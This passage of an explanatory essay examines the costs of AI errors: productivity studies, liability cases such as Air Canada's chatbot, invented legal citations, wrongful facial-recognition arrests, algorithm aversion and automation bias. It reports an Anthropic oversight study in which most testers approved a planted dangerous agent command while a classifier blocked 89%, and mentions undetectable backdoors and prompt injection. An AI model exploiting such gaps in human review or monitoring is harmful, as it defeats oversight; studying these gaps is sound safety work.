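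The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis of the second trial, found speed-ups of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. An estimate of what selection might be hiding was 20%, but its author deliberately chose values that favoured a large speed-up.

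So it would be wrong to say that AI slows programmers down today. But the first trial still shows that programmers can sincerely report that AI saved them time when it slowed them down. Their reluctance to work without AI is also ambiguous, since it could mean that AI now saves them a lot of time or that programming without it has become unpleasant.

Users' own reports have since become much more favorable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people spend some of the time they save on things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly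 needed one, the tool saved much less than a week of useful work. In the formula, *v* should reflect what the result is worth to the user, which may be far less than the value of the time needed to produce it by hand.

METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unlikely to be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

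A tool can also help one worker more than it helps the company as a whole. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that companies produced 30% more code with AI, while the average time to review and merge a set of changes rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reported that their data covered more than 700 companies, and that the rate at which these companies completed planned features and other tasks did not change significantly. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often. The extra days may include time spent waiting in a queue, so they don't measure the reviewers' labour directly. But a programmer who counts only the hours she saves in writing code will overlook the extra work her colleagues do to check it.

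Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a similar conclusion. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at higher values one can more easily replace the other. At 0.25, a company gains little from much more AI-written code unless people also do more work. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

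### Why professionals use AI or avoid it

Outside programming, the consequences of an error can be harder to quantify. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI in medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare. Most were practitioners, and the others were researchers who had worked closely with them. Their reasons for using or not using AI concerned their own background, their opinion of the AI, the consequences they might face, and the effects on others, such as patients or employers.

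Many of the interviewees' remarks fit the expected-gain formula. A public health worker was comfortable asking AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong one doesn't work when you type it in. Here *c* is close to zero and *d* is high, at least for errors that stop the formula from working. Interviewees in medicine were more willing to use AI for administration than for decisions about patients, where *L* is much larger.

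Individual users bear much of that loss. Some software vendors offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but one interviewee pointed out that the lawyer is still solely responsible to the client. Another said that doctors who carry expensive malpractice insurance don't want to take instructions from an algorithm unless they are also relieved of liability. Uncertainty can also deter people from using these tools, and interviewees complained that nobody knew whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be blamed.

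But high stakes don't always deter professionals. Lawyers use AI to search case documents for evidence, even though missing an important document could have serious legal consequences. Journalists and public sector workers use similar tools. Clinicians rarely use them to search patient histories, although it could save them a lot of work. Yu and colleagues suggest that lawyers see a clear benefit in faster research, which also makes their services cheaper for clients. Clinicians doubt that AI adds much to the validated methods they already have, such as established risk scores. A high *L* can therefore be acceptable if *v* is also high, and *v* depends on how good the alternative is.

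Doing a task by hand may have value beyond the result. One interviewee said that junior lawyers used to know the whole case because they had read every document, and that this knowledge was useful in itself. A firm would overlook this benefit if it compared only the documents that the lawyer and the AI found.

Expertise affects both how useful a tool is and how easily its user can spot errors. Specialists often prefer their own judgement, while journalists may welcome help because they cover subjects they know little about. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI was least helpful on the most familiar tasks. But people who know little about a subject are also less able to spot an error, so *d* may be lowest for the users with the highest *v*.

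The study is too small to show how common any of these reasons are. It included only two people from law, and the researchers found some candidates through articles they had published about AI. What people said in interviews about their choices may also differ from what they do.

Opinions of AI can go out of date. One interviewee, a public health worker, asked a model to explain vaccines with an analogy tailored to Black and African American communities, and it suggested a bulletproof vest. For Latino and Hispanic communities, it suggested a soccer game. When the interviewee tried again later, the model no longer gave such a response, but someone who had given up after the first attempt would have had no reason to know that.

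## Who bears the cost of the mistakes

The expected-gain formula includes only the losses that fall on the firm using the tool. If most of the losses from errors fall on other people, a firm can profit from a tool that does more harm than good overall, and it has little reason to stop using it.

### How the choice changes when others pay

Suppose the building firm's agent also answers homeowners' questions, and it tells one of them that she can safely knock down a wall that supports her ceiling and part of her neighbour's. If she knocks it down, the cost of the damage could fall on the AI company that built the agent (the vendor), the building firm (the deployer), the homeowner (the user) or the neighbour (a third party), who has never heard of the agent.

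The invented figures are the same as before: one error in ten, £10 saved by each correct answer, and a £2 check that catches 80% of errors. Each missed error costs £1,000 in total, but the firm considers only its own share:

| Firm's share of the £1,000 | Firm's best choice | Firm's gain per answer | Others' loss per answer | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | Don't use the agent | £0 | £0 | £0 |
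| £300 | Use it and check | £1 | £14 | −£13 |
| £20 | Use it unchecked | £7 | £98 | −£91 |

If the firm bears the whole loss, it won't use the agent, just as it wouldn't for payments. If it bears only £20 of the loss, perhaps in lost goodwill, its best option is to use the agent without checking its work, although homeowners and neighbours then lose far more than the firm gains. The agent is equally unreliable in all three cases.

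This can happen even if nobody at the firm is callous. The director sees the time the agent saves, but he may never hear about the ceiling.

It also matters whether the homeowner or the vendor pays for the damage. The homeowner can check only the answers she receives, and she probably knows less about walls than the firm does. The vendor could correct a recurring fault for all its customers at once, but it has little financial reason to if it pays for none of the damage.

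### Why bad products can survive in a market

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that misplaced incentives make systems insecure at least as much as technical difficulty does. He expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. His first example was fraud at cash machines. It was much rarer in the United States, where banks had to prove a disputed withdrawal was genuine, than in countries where customers had to prove it wasn't, even though American banks spent less on security. The burden of proof may explain the difference, but these countries also differed in other ways.

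Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anderson pointed out that software markets often favour the first company to enter, because each new user makes a product more valuable to the others and switching is expensive. It can therefore be rational for a company to release a faulty product early and fix it in later versions.

Buyers may also be unable to tell good products from bad ones. Anderson illustrated this with the economist George Akerlof's 1970 theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left on the market. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

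A vendor that spends heavily on making its agent reliable could face the same difficulty. If the building firm can't tell which agent is more reliable, it will choose the cheaper one, and the careful vendor will struggle to recover its costs. But unlike most used-car buyers, the firm can try an agent on a few hundred of its own invoices before committing. This would reveal many ordinary errors but probably not a backdoor, which stays hidden until the right signal appears. Akerlof's problem may therefore be worse for protection against attacks than for everyday reliability.

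Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, the vendor pays the evaluator. Anderson warned that vendors would look for the least demanding evaluator. He also observed that managers often knowingly buy flawed products from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

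### Why users ignore advice to check

Vendors and employers often tell people to check what an AI produces. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Cormac Herley (2009) explained why users might sensibly ignore similar advice about computer security. Following it takes every user some effort every day, while attacks harm only a few.

He described an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Any precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. He estimated that if people spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from such fraud. Banks also reimbursed most of the stolen money, so users had even less to gain from taking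 precautions.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Someone who asks ten questions a day and takes two minutes to check each answer spends about 120 hours a year on checking. If unchecked errors would waste ten hours of her time a year, she is right not to check every answer. She would do better to check only the answers that could cause serious trouble if wrong.

One weakness in Herley's argument is that actual losses don't show how bad things would be if everyone ignored the advice. Some people take precautions, which may discourage attackers. His reasoning also justifies carelessness only if the effort and the harm are added up across everyone affected. A lawyer who skips a check to save herself an hour may force a judge and an opposing lawyer to spend several extra hours each.

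### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the discount.

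Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this a "remarkable submission" because it effectively treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

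Air Canada also claimed that the terms of its contract protected it, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence because the airline never provided the relevant terms. A company that does provide them might have more success, so the decision is narrower than it may sound.

Moffatt also pursued the claim for over a year, which few people would do for C$650. Suppose a chatbot misleads 100 passengers in the same way and five of them go to a tribunal. The passengers lose C$65,088 in total, but the airline pays only about C$4,060. A rule that makes the deployer pay may therefore leave most of the loss with users.

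### Invented court citations

When a lawyer files a document containing cases that an AI made up, courts usually hold the lawyer responsible. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. He listed 1,352 cases in April 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,203 by October, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support, which is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

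Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the database's 1,492 American entries on 12 October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reported that a separate Canadian database, run by Courtready, listed 284 decisions by November, and that people representing themselves accounted for 83% of those reviewed. A British barrister's list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

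American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the 587 entries recorded a payment above $1. The median of those payments was $3,000, and the largest Vaquill found was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Courts or professional bodies imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases.

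Some lawyers repeated the mistake after a warning. In the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation, and so did a later brief. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself.

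A lawyer at one of the largest American firms lost an argument in an Alabama bankruptcy court with filings that contained invented citations, then asked the court to reconsider in a motion that contained even more. Her firm paid over $55,000 towards the other side's fees, according to The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* (2026). In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course (The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). We can't tell from these cases how often lawyers repeat the mistake, because there is no second case to find when a lawyer learns from a first warning.

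The mistakes often harm other people too. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer's client lost the case by default judgment because of his filings. He later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, but this didn't restore his client's defence. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that when filers don't verify citations, the work passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges.

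Better models have not removed this burden. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The newest models tested were from late 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

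### Wrongful arrests

Third parties have the least say in whether anyone uses a system. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his family, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a blurred image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams had not chosen the software or agreed to any terms, and he had no chance to check the match before the police acted on it.

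He sued the city and its police, and in 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000. Some of the cost therefore reached the deployer four years late, but the money came from the city's budget, not from the officers who had trusted the match. The city also agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

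The publicity around his arrest did not prevent another. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a false match. Her arrest came before the settlement, so it can't show whether the new rules work.

### Contracts, insurance and liability law

Vendors can use contracts to limit their share of a loss. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI tells users to evaluate the accuracy of its output and caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month and lost $10,000 because of a wrong answer could recover at most $240 under these terms, unless local law overrode them.

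Insurance spreads losses among many firms, which protects each from ruin but may make them less careful. Some insurers have started to limit this protection. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A firm whose insurer adopts these clauses has to bear more of its own losses. It might then check more, but if it goes bankrupt, the people it harmed may get nothing.

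The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or a company that paid a false invoice. A German homeowner with a collapsed ceiling might have a claim, though lawyers could dispute whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but abandoned them in 2025.

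### Whether bearing the cost makes people more careful

The growing number of court cases over invented citations is weak evidence that penalties don't deter lawyers. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported in April that sanctions were rising along with the number of cases, and some judges have written that lighter sanctions failed to deter lawyers. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. If that number tripled while the share with invented citations halved, the number of cases would still rise by 50%.

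The penalties may also be too small or too rare to make checking worthwhile. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one bad one, if the errors were independent. If checking all ten takes time worth $500 to a lawyer on a fixed fee, and courts catch one bad brief in ten and impose the median $3,000, a lawyer who never checks can expect to pay about $150 per brief in penalties. Courts would have to catch about a third of the bad briefs before checking saved her money. She also risks her reputation and her licence, which may matter far more to her than $3,000.

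People who represent themselves face less risk of punishment. Droit-inc reported that 77% of the 250 Canadian proceedings reviewed ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Harsher sanctions might not help much, since many of these people don't know that AI can invent cases and can't afford the commercial databases needed to verify them.

Even organisations with a lot to lose don't always protect themselves. According to IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 92% of organisations that suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. Breaches involving AI tools that staff used without approval cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches worldwide. But these figures cover only organisations that suffered a breach, so they leave out any that took precautions and avoided one.

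There is also some evidence that liability encourages care. This fits the cash-machine comparison, and Detroit changed its arrest rules as part of a settlement. Banks may be cautious with agents for the same reason. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), the head of a company that sells banks software for controlling agents says no vendor can promise to catch every prompt injection. He also says that in his company's deployments, agents make recommendations and people approve anything significant. However, he has a product to sell and would not discuss individual customers.

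Making checks easier could achieve more than raising penalties, especially for people who now lack the means to check. The best system Liu and colleagues tested, an agent running GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors they had planted in legal texts. But judging from its overall score, only about four in ten of the citations it flagged were wrong, so a person would still have to look up many correct ones.

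Demir tested a cheaper method on multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. Some questions had no correct option. He compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The decision models cost about six cents or less per 1,000 questions. The number of wrong citations halved when he accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed. The remaining questions went to a person for review, so the method still depends on someone being willing to check them.

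## How people respond after seeing a system fail

In a series of experiments, people who watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though its mistakes were smaller than their own. AI use has nonetheless risen, which suggests that people don't always react this way. Other research helps explain the rise by showing that people often welcome an algorithm's advice before they have seen it fail, and that many stop looking for errors once a machine has worked well for a while.

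### Experiments in which people abandoned a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's later performance as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that a statistical model estimated the applicants' percentiles from the same data.

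The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers, another saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

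People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. On a five-point scale, participants without practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's results rated theirs at 2.49. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

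Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts. Among participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

The business-school model was not very good. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while guessing the 50th percentile every time would miss by about 25. Participants had reason to be disappointed, but less reason to prefer their own forecasts, which missed by about 27. People reacted the same way to a much better model, which ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. It missed by about four places out of 50, while people missed by about eight.

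People also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride is not the whole explanation either. They seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, but this compares results from two separate experiments.

### How a little control restores use

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They told participants the model's average error, then asked them to choose between its forecasts and their own. Some participants could not change the model's forecasts, some could adjust each one slightly, and others could overrule half of them.

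| Task and participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Students' maths scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any change to 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Airline passengers by state, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 places), 77% (any change to 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Students' maths scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |

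The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. People also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. In the last experiment in the table, those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. People who could make small adjustments generally forecast better than those who couldn't make any, because more of them used the model. Greater freedom helped less. In the airline experiment, people who could completely overrule ten forecasts did no better than those who couldn't change any.

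These participants made their choice before they had any experience with the model. In a further experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to use the model for ten forecasts, either as it was or with the option to adjust it. The participants learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, kept more confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to continue using it.

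Most AI tools offer far more control than this. A chatbot's user can rewrite any sentence, and the building firm's bookkeeper can correct an amount before the agent pays it. But if being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles is enough to persuade people to use it, an approval button might also reassure users who almost never use it to stop anything.

### When people prefer the algorithm

People don't start out averse to algorithms in every setting. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

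The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and changed to 153 would have moved half the way, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from people. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers in the field had predicted the opposite.

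The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy.

These results are compatible with the earlier experiments, because nobody in the photograph task saw the algorithm make a mistake before deciding how much to trust it. Logg and colleagues also point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who had no practice chose the model more often than the human. Algorithm aversion in those experiments was a reaction to seeing errors, though later writers often cited the experiments as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

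Reviews of many experiments suggest that any general aversion to AI is modest and may be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that people responded to AI less favourably than to humans by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would respond more favourably than one judging AI about 56% of the time. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies.

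But the reviews don't all agree. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who had to act on advice from bystanders who only evaluated it, and reports a strong preference for human advice. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 results from 327 marketing studies and concluded that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but still value their performance. This fits the surveys in which many people use AI without trusting it. These reviews mostly cover how people respond to AI compared with humans, which is a broader question than how they respond after AI fails.

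### Why long runs of correct output reduce checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Complacency, a related term, means paying less attention to a machine because it has usually worked. Both can develop gradually, since every check takes effort and most checks of a good system find nothing.

Checking less can be sensible, since by the expected-gain formula given earlier, a check is no longer worth doing once errors become rare enough. Similarly, in Gans's model of jagged AI, users gain less from knowing which tasks an AI is likely to get wrong as the AI becomes more reliable. But someone who stops checking also loses their best source of information about the error rate.

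Suppose the building firm's agent makes an error in 5% of payments, and each error costs £100. A £2 check that catches 80% of errors is worth doing, because it saves £4 on average. The bookkeeper skips the checks during a busy month and learns of only one error in five, perhaps because a supplier complains. The agent therefore seems to have an error rate of 1%. At that rate, a check would save only 80p, so she doesn't resume checking, and the firm loses an average of £2 more per payment than it would with checks.

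Her problem is the reverse of the abstention trap, in which people who give up on a tool never learn that it has improved. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake in a theoretical model. A worker who believes an AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, may rely on it too much. A worker who underestimates the AI does more work by hand and may miss real gains.

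Experience is an even worse guide to rare disasters. Suppose one payment in 10,000 contains an error that costs the firm £100,000. A £2 check that catches 80% of these errors saves an average of £8 per payment, so it is well worth doing. But the bookkeeper releases only forty payments a month, so even if she never checks, she has about a 95% chance of going a year without a disaster.

If a disaster happens, she'll probably check carefully for a while. But at forty payments a month, the next one would come after about 21 years, on average. Until then, she would spend time on each check and find nothing. Her colleagues at other firms, who have had no disaster, have even less reason to change their habits unless they hear about hers and believe it could happen to them.

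### Calibration debt

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that satisfactory everyday use increases people's reliance on a system faster than independent evidence justifies, especially when its output is fluent and convenient. They call the growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". They also argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct this gap, so it may become visible only when an important decision goes wrong.

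Kasneci and Kasneci support parts of this argument with experiments, including some of language models from 2025, in which users often accepted incorrect recommendations, and explanations did not consistently help them rely on AI only when they should. But these studies don't measure a debt that builds up over months of use. The curve that illustrates the gap is not plotted from data, and the researchers describe their article as a perspective that doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

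They propose that an auditor measure excess reliance by comparing, across a set of decisions, how much people relied on the AI with how much reliance was justified. The auditor would then add up the excess, giving some decisions more weight than others. For the building firm, this might mean counting the payments that the bookkeeper should have checked but released unread, with a £20,000 payment counting for more than a £20 one. Nobody has yet shown that such a score predicts accidents.

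The debt metaphor can also mislead, because the gap between the believed and actual error rates may close without anyone becoming more careful. If the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1% next year, the bookkeeper's belief that it errs on 1% of payments will become correct, and she may suffer no harm from her earlier carelessness. She is less likely to escape harm if people are trying to exploit the agent, since they can look for whatever she has stopped checking.

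A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that reviewers may approve most outputs because the system is good or because their review is only a formality. They recommend planting known errors in ordinary work to see how many the reviewers catch.

### How often testers refused a dangerous command

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on users of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, though some may do so because they want something different, not because the plan is unsafe.

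Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

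Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repeated harmless requests may have worn down their attention. However, testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

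The same post promotes "auto mode" as an alternative to manual approval. In this mode, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, called a classifier, decides whether the agent may proceed. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would not have stopped the other 11%.

Human review added almost nothing to the classifier because the testers rarely caught what it missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, the testers caught six. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

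Anthropic's own staff wrote up the results, and the company had a commercial interest in them because it published the study while making auto mode the default for many customers. The testers had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for people protecting their own work.

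The comparison also leaves out false alarms. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how lawyers should use AI, explains that measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but would be useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study.

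Even so, other evidence from Anthropic suggests that many users don't want to review each command. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about the kind of command it runs most often. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. These figures come from people's own work, so the experiment's artificial setting can't explain them.

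The test also shows how much a check's value depends on who does it. In the expected-gain example, with one error in ten tasks and £100 lost per missed error, a £2 check that caught only 13.6% of errors would save £1.36 per task, less than it costs.

### Why people drop some tools and over-rely on others

In the forecasting experiments, participants saw the model's answer beside the correct one 10 or 15 times in a row, so its errors were easy to see. People who use AI at work seldom get feedback like this, and they can't turn against a system over errors they don't notice. An invented court citation looks like a real one, and a slightly wrong total looks plausible. In the Anthropic study, the danger was visible on the screen, but most testers approved it anyway.

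The forecasters also had an easy alternative to the model, because they had to enter their own forecasts whichever option they chose. The model therefore saved them no work, and its only advantage, accuracy, may have seemed small once they had seen it err. Most people use AI at least partly to save effort, which may be why many programmers in METR's first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. A useful follow-up would repeat the 2015 experiment but let participants who choose the model go home early. If many more participants then chose the model after seeing its mistakes, saved effort would explain much of the difference between the forecasters and the programmers.

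Some people have no good human alternative. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still think its advice is better than none. We can learn little about people in her position from the forecasting experiments, because every participant could use a human forecast instead.

Participants in the 2015 experiments also had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, and in three of the five experiments this choice covered ten forecasts at once. In later experiments, far more people used the model when they could make small changes to its forecasts. Chatbot users can also keep the tool for some jobs but not others. *From Process to Evidence* uses the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies with a system's strengths and weaknesses in particular functions. After one absurd mistake, the bookkeeper may never let the agent read handwriting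 again but still use it for printed invoices. A survey would count her as a user before and after the mistake, so algorithm aversion could be common without reducing the number of people who use AI.

There is good evidence that seeing a model's errors and being able to adjust its forecasts both affect people's use of it, because the experiments varied each at random. The effects of saved effort, missing alternatives and a wide choice of tasks are more speculative. Testing them would require following people for months as they used the same AI for several kinds of work, and recording which errors they noticed and what they did next.

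The participants in these experiments could use their own forecasts instead of the model's, but some people have to keep using a tool after it fails. A programmer whose employer requires an AI assistant, for example, can only decide how carefully to check its work. With a deadline approaching, she may check less even if she trusts the assistant less than before.

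## How organisations come to accept known faults

An employer that makes staff use a fallible tool has to settle which failures it will tolerate, but may never do so in one deliberate decision. It may instead relax a limit each time a fault proves harmless, follow its competitors, overlook tools that staff installed themselves, or switch on a feature in software it already had.

### The Challenger launch decision

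The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain why NASA kept launching the space shuttle with a fault its engineers had known about for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced the fault from its first appearance to the accident.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They looked for the cause, tested how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and noted that a second ring sat behind the first. They judged the risk acceptable, and the next flight landed safely.

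The damage came back in 1984, and engineers treated it as something they had seen before and understood. In April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal, and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

On 27 January 1986, a freezing night was forecast before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Morton Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

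Vaughan found that the same cycle repeated in the years before the accident. A sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The safe flight then counted as evidence at the next review. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. Because they were mostly following the rules, the drift was hard for anyone inside NASA to see.

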